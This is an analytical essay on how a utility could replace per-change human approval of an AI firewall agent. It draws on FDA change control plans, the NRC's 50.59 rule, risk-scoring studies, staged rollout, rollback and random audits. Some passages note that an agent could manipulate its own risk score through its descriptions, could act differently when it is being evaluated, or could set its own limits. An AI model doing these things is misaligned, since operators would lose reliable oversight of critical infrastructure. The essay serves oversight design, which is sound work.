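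Regulators' statements about AI tend to be less specific about approval. Ofcom's 2024 resilience guidance discusses AI in networks but doesn't specify who must approve a change. NERC's white paper and NIST's request for information about securing agents impose no duties.

### Silence is not permission

CIP-010-5 does not mention AI, but its requirement that operators authorise and test changes applies to an agent's changes as much as to an engineer's. The British two-person rule likewise covers every significant change to a security critical function, including changes made by an agent.

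Enforcement can also change without a change in the rules. FERC's auditors were already looking at AI tools in 2026, although nobody had added AI to the CIP standards. Regulators also express views in consultations, speeches and private meetings with operators, so the lack of a published rule on agents is weak evidence of what a regulator would accept. An operator planning to give an agent access to important equipment would do better to ask its regulator first and keep a record of the answer.

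Voluntary guidance can matter after something goes wrong, because many telecom laws require "appropriate and proportionate" measures. If an operator let an agent reset core routers without approval and the network failed, a regulator could point out that six national agencies had named system resets as an action that a person should review. The operator would then need a good explanation for choosing a different safeguard.

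An operator can follow the guidance and still breach its legal obligations. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that their document does not override existing ones. For example, a US utility that had one engineer approve an agent's firewall rule at a high-impact control centre would have done what the agencies recommend, but it would still violate CIP-010 if nobody had tested the rule first.

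## What could do the work of approving each change?

An operator could replace much of the approval work with limits that people agree on in advance, close review of the riskiest changes, automatic checks that limit the damage from mistakes, and audits of a random sample of changes. The operator would still have to decide who is responsible for a change that nobody examined.

### Approving a plan instead of each change

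A US manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before selling the new version. This is awkward for devices that use AI, because manufacturers often retrain the models. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

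According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including how often the manufacturer expects to make it and whether software will make it automatically
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

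The FDA's current version, issued in August 2025, has the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the plan is authorised. If it doesn't, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, software examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the plan lets the manufacturer make it more sensitive and support more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then trains it to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function performs as well as the old one, but it needs a new application because the plan did not include it. In another example, the plan covers improving recommended ventilator settings for one group of patients, but the manufacturer can't follow the protocol and has to judge the results against a different standard.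 That change also needs a new application.

A utility could write a standing authorisation in the same form. It would resemble an ITIL standard change, except that it would specify the tests instead of every step. If the firewall agent found a quicker way to connect vendors, such as a permanent tunnel into the control centre, somebody would have to approve the new method first, even if it worked well.

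The FDA's example of a patient monitor also includes a safeguard against slow decline. The manufacturer may retrain the monitor to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original device. Suppose "nearly as many" means within two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower detection by ten points without breaking the limit. Comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to two points. A utility should likewise compare every new version of its agent with the one it first approved.

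The FDA's plans cover changes to the AI product itself, while a firewall agent changes other equipment, possibly hundreds of times a day. The FDA is also still cautious about changes that software makes automatically. It will consider plans that include them, but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them and discuss them with the agency first. Someone outside the company also reviews every plan, whereas a utility could write and sign its own authorisation under CIP-010-5.

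### When a nuclear plant has to ask

The FDA authorises a list of changes that a company may make. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead lists the effects that require its consent. Its rule is 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces. A plant's owner may change the plant or the procedures described in its safety report without asking, unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or would do any of the following:

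- make an accident covered by the safety report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
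- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the methods of analysis in the safety report

The owner must write down why none of these criteria applies whenever it makes a change on its own authority, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The written record is more useful than a signature because an inspector can read the reasons and disagree with them.

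A utility could use similar questions to decide which of its agent's changes need a person's approval. An ordinary program can check whether a firewall rule opens a port, but it takes judgement to tell whether a change could cause a new kind of failure. At Optus, isolating the firewall created a risk that the earlier upgrades had not, and three reviewers missed it. As with ITIL's categories, the agent should not make this decision itself, so the utility should give the questions to someone else or turn them into tests for a program to run.

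The nuclear rule is a precedent for asking the regulator for approval less often, but it still requires the owner to evaluate each change.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting reactor owners use calculated probabilities to show that a change increases risk only minimally. This option would supplement the existing analysis, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the limits. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of damaging the reactor core, and the plant's total yearly chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

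The limit on the total matters because small increases add up. Even at a plant that started with no risk, 200 changes just under the first limit would use up the total. An agent that made 50 such changes a day would reach it in four days. An agent's authorisation therefore needs a cumulative limit too, such as a maximum number of outside addresses that can reach the control centre.

The NRC would also stop approving some computer models individually if it had approved the owner's process for checking them. This resembles authorising a system instead of each change, except that the regulator approves the process. The committee supports the proposal overall but found little guidance on how owners should judge whether a plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of protection. It recommended that the NRC examine these judgements closely in its early audits of "licensee self-approvals". The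 NRC has asked whether its proposal works for plants with digital systems, and in August it expected to publish the final rule in December 2026, according to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026).

### Sending people the riskiest changes

Under either approach, people still have to review some changes, and they stop reviewing them properly when they get too many. Some companies now score the risk of each change automatically so that people can concentrate on the changes with the highest scores.

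The best experiment so far is a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues). It covered more than 15,000 code changes that a language model had rated among the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra expert reviewer. A change's author had to give a reason to go ahead without an expert's approval, unless they had added a safe way to roll the change back. These changes drew more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

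The trial shows that extra attention can take little effort when few changes receive it. It is weaker evidence that the changes became safer, because the researchers measured reviewers' activity and the model's own scores, not outages. The trial also excluded configuration changes, such as changes to firewall rules.

Meta reports that its risk scores also helped it end major code freezes, periods when nobody may release changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) tested risk scoring as an alternative to freezes at Amazon's Prime Video. On average, the best model found 83% of the risky changes in Prime Video's data and a public dataset. The number of lines changed was a poor guide to risk, much worse than the complexity of the code. A utility should therefore be wary of exempting changes because they are short, since a single line can open its control centre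 to an outside company.

*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Royal Bank of Canada, is closer to a utility's situation because it covers infrastructure and configuration as well as software. The person requesting a change filled in a questionnaire, which the bank used to rate the change's risk. About four approvers then looked at each request. The study found that the questionnaire had flagged only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. It attributes this partly to people who know how to answer so that a change looks safe.

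Their replacement is a statistical model whose inputs include how important the affected application is, how many other systems depend on it, and whether similar changes have caused incidents. The first two relate to the damage a failure could do, which Rogers's algorithm did not weigh properly. In a test, the model flagged 22 of 35 changes that had caused major incidents (63%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 77%.

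The model also flagged 18 of the 168 other changes. It raised fewer false alarms than correct ones, but the test contained a far higher proportion of dangerous changes than ordinary work does. Suppose a utility's agent makes 400 changes a day, 8 of them faulty. A model with the same error rates would flag about 5 of the faulty changes and 42 of the sound ones. Approvers with a total of 480 minutes a day could spend about ten minutes on each flagged change. If they caught 60% of the faults in those changes, about five faulty changes a day would still get through. They would miss seven by glancing at every change, so sorting by risk helps, but five is too many for it to be enough on its own.

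An agent could also influence its own score if it chooses the change's category and writes its description. The most influential input to the bank's model was whether the change was standard, and the model uses the written description and plans to search for similar changes. The utility should derive such inputs from the change itself, for example by having a program work out which machines a new rule exposes.

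Arulpragasam and colleagues decided against having a language model assign the scores, because it might rate the same change differently an hour later and an auditor could not accept that. Meta does use a language model, so companies disagree about how much this matters. A more basic problem is that a utility may have too few failures to learn from. The bank had only about 183 changes that caused major incidents in five and a half years. *DRS-OSS* (2025) offers an open-source scoring tool that teams can retrain, but a utility with three serious incidents on record would gain little from retraining it.

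### Limiting the damage

Some faults will get past any reviewer or score, so the operator also needs ways to contain them. One is a staged rollout, which means making a change in a small part of the system first and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. Software companies call the first stage a canary deployment. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, and each goes through automated tests, review and a canary deployment.

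A utility could add a firewall rule at one substation and wait a day before moving to the next. If the rule blocked the substation's measurements, the utility would lose data from one site instead of forty. But a staged rollout reveals only the faults that appear during the wait. A rule that admits 255 unnecessary addresses would seem to work at all forty sites. Faults can also depend on local equipment, and a trial at three sites has a 73% chance of missing a fault that appears at one site in ten.

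Automatic rollback shortens the failures that a test can detect. It should not depend on the agent, because a bad rule can cut the agent off from the firewall. Some firewalls and routers apply a new configuration provisionally and restore the old one unless they receive a confirmation within a set time, such as ten minutes. A change that breaks the connection also blocks the confirmation, so the device reverses it. This kind of rollback might have shortened the Rogers outage by restoring the deleted filter, although the crashed core routers might still have needed a restart.

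Rollback restores the old setting but does not undo everything that happened while the setting was wrong. Reconnecting a substation ends a power cut, but by then a factory may have lost a day's production, and a patient at home may have been without a ventilator. Operators should therefore judge whether a change is reversible by its effects on people and equipment rather than by whether software can restore the old setting.

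The tests that trigger a rollback should not come from the agent or from another agent on the same model, since either could repeat the same misreading. At least one test should be an ordinary program that compares the rule with the original request.

Each agent needs its own account, and the account that writes a rule should not be able to apply it, edit the tests or delete the logs. This limits what an intruder can do by taking over one agent.

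### A standing authorisation for the firewall agent

The utility could combine these ideas by authorising its agent to close ports or restore earlier rules at one site at a time. The firewall would automatically roll back any change that failed a test, and a person would still have to approve every port opening.

This is a sensible limit. Closing a port gives nobody new access, and a mistake usually becomes obvious when something stops working. An unnecessary opening, by contrast, can go unnoticed for years. The list of actions is also short enough for engineers to consider what would happen if each occurred at the worst moment, as they do for automatic protection schemes. But the wording still leaves several gaps.

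Firewalls have rules that block traffic as well as rules that allow it. Deleting a blocking rule can open a port, even though it looks like cleanup, and so can changing the order of the rules. The program that enforces the authorisation therefore can't rely on the type of command. It has to compare what traffic could pass before and after the change, and refuse any change that would let new traffic in.

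Restoring an earlier rule can open a port too. Suppose staff delete a vendor's rule in March because the contract has ended. In April, the agent notices failed connections from the vendor's server and restores the rule. To prevent this, the authorisation should let the agent restore a rule only if the agent itself removed it, a person approved the original, and the rule has not expired.

Closing a port can also be dangerous. If the port carries commands to a substation, the control room could lose the ability to open a breaker there. A rollback ten minutes later would be too late if the operator needed the breaker before then. The table shows how a more careful authorisation might treat the agent's requests.

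| Request | Can the agent proceed alone? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Close a port that nothing has used for 90 days | Yes | The port is not on a protected list |
| Restore a rule the agent removed yesterday | Yes | A person approved the rule and it is still valid |
| Restore a rule that staff removed | No | Staff may have had a good reason |
| Delete a rule that blocks traffic | No, if new traffic could pass | It has the same effect as opening a port |
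| Close a port that carries substation commands | No | Rollback may come too late |
| Open the vendor's port | No | An intruder could use it before anyone noticed |
| Change the tests or the protected list | No | The agent would be setting its own limits |

A rule that limits the agent to one site at a time also needs a minimum wait between sites, or the agent could work through forty sites in forty minutes. Automatic rollback doesn't replace the test that CIP-010 requires before a change at a high-impact control centre.

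People still have to set the limits, and a mistake in the limits affects every change the agent makes under them. But people can give the limits far more attention than they can give each change. Approvers who spent one working week on the authorisation would have 2,400 minutes for a single document, instead of 1.2 minutes for each change. They could use some of that time to try to get harmful changes past the enforcing program. The authorisation should also expire, perhaps after six months, so that somebody has to reconsider it as the network changes.

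### Checking a random sample

Nobody reviews the agent's permitted changes before they reach the live firewall. The utility can have people examine a random sample afterwards to estimate how many are faulty.

Suppose again that the agent makes 400 changes a day and 2% of them, or 8, are faulty. Auditors pick 20 of the 400 at random. Each has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 20 are sound is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the auditors recognise every fault they look at, they will therefore find at least one faulty change on about a third of days. If they recognise only 60% of faults, that falls to about one day in five.

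The auditors see only 5% of the changes and, on average, 5% of the faults, so more than seven of the eight faulty changes stay in place each day. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) uses the same arithmetic as a baseline at Meta, where holding back a random share of code changes would stop, on average, the same share of severe faults. Risk scoring is worth having only if it catches more faults than a random sample of the same size.

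The sample is much more useful for measuring the agent. In 30 days, the auditors check 600 changes and should find about 12 faulty ones. If an update doubled the agent's fault rate, they should find about 24. The utility could suspend the agent whenever a 30-day sample contained 20 or more faulty changes. If the fault rate were still 2%, this would happen by chance about one month in fifty. If it had risen to 4%, it would happen about four months in five. At 12 minutes per change, the audit would take half of the approvers' 480 minutes a day, leaving the other half for requests to open ports and changes with high risk scores.

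An audit sample misses most rare failures. Suppose one change in 10,000 could cause a blackout. At 400 changes a day, the agent makes such a change every 25 days on average, but the auditors would see one only about every 500 days. About 20 would have gone live by then. A clean audit doesn't rule out common faults either. If the auditors found nothing wrong in 600 changes, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or two faulty changes a day. The utility therefore has to prevent rare disasters by limiting what the agent can do, and use the audit to track common faults.

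Agents may behave differently when they are under evaluation, so a program that the agent can't reach should wait until the agent has finished its changes and then choose which ones to audit. Auditors should compare each change with the original request before they read the agent's explanation. They should check a larger share of changes whenever the agent gets a new kind of permission, for the same reason that ACRS wants early audits of nuclear self-approvals.

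### Who answers for the change?

Approval is also meant to coordinate work, assign responsibility and leave a record. The alternatives do these jobs unevenly.

| Alternative | Catches faults | Coordinates work | Assigns responsibility | Leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits approved in advance | Blocks the kinds that people foresaw | Only if the limits include schedules and freezes | For the limits, but not for each choice within them | Of what the agent was allowed to do |
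| Sorting by risk | Helps people find more, but misses faults with low scores | No | Only for the changes that people examine | Of the score, and of the reasons if the model can give them |
| Staged rollout and automatic rollback | Contains those that a test detects | A little, by keeping changes apart | No | Of tests and reversals |
| Sampled audit | Finds a few, after the change | No | Only for the audit itself | Of how often the agent is wrong |

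Coordination is the easier gap to fill. Before applying a change, a program can check a shared calendar for conflicting work and check whether the control room has frozen changes because of a storm. It should obey the freeze even if the change has a low risk score, because the control room may need its staff for other work.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody approves each change. Suppose the agent closes a port at 3 a.m., within its authorisation, and a substation's measurements stop. The people who signed the authorisation accepted that the agent could close ports like this one, but no person decided to close it. The utility still answers to its regulator, but internally the people who wrote the limits can blame those who wrote the test, who can blame the agent's vendor. The nuclear rule avoids some of this by requiring written reasons for every change, but a utility's staff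 cannot write an evaluation for each change when its agent makes 400 a day.

The utility could instead make one named manager responsible for everything the agent does within its limits, which would give the manager a personal reason to keep those limits narrow. The manager would need to see the audit results, be reachable while the agent is working, and have the authority to narrow the limits or stop the agent. Without that authority, the manager's name on the authorisation would be another nominal approval.
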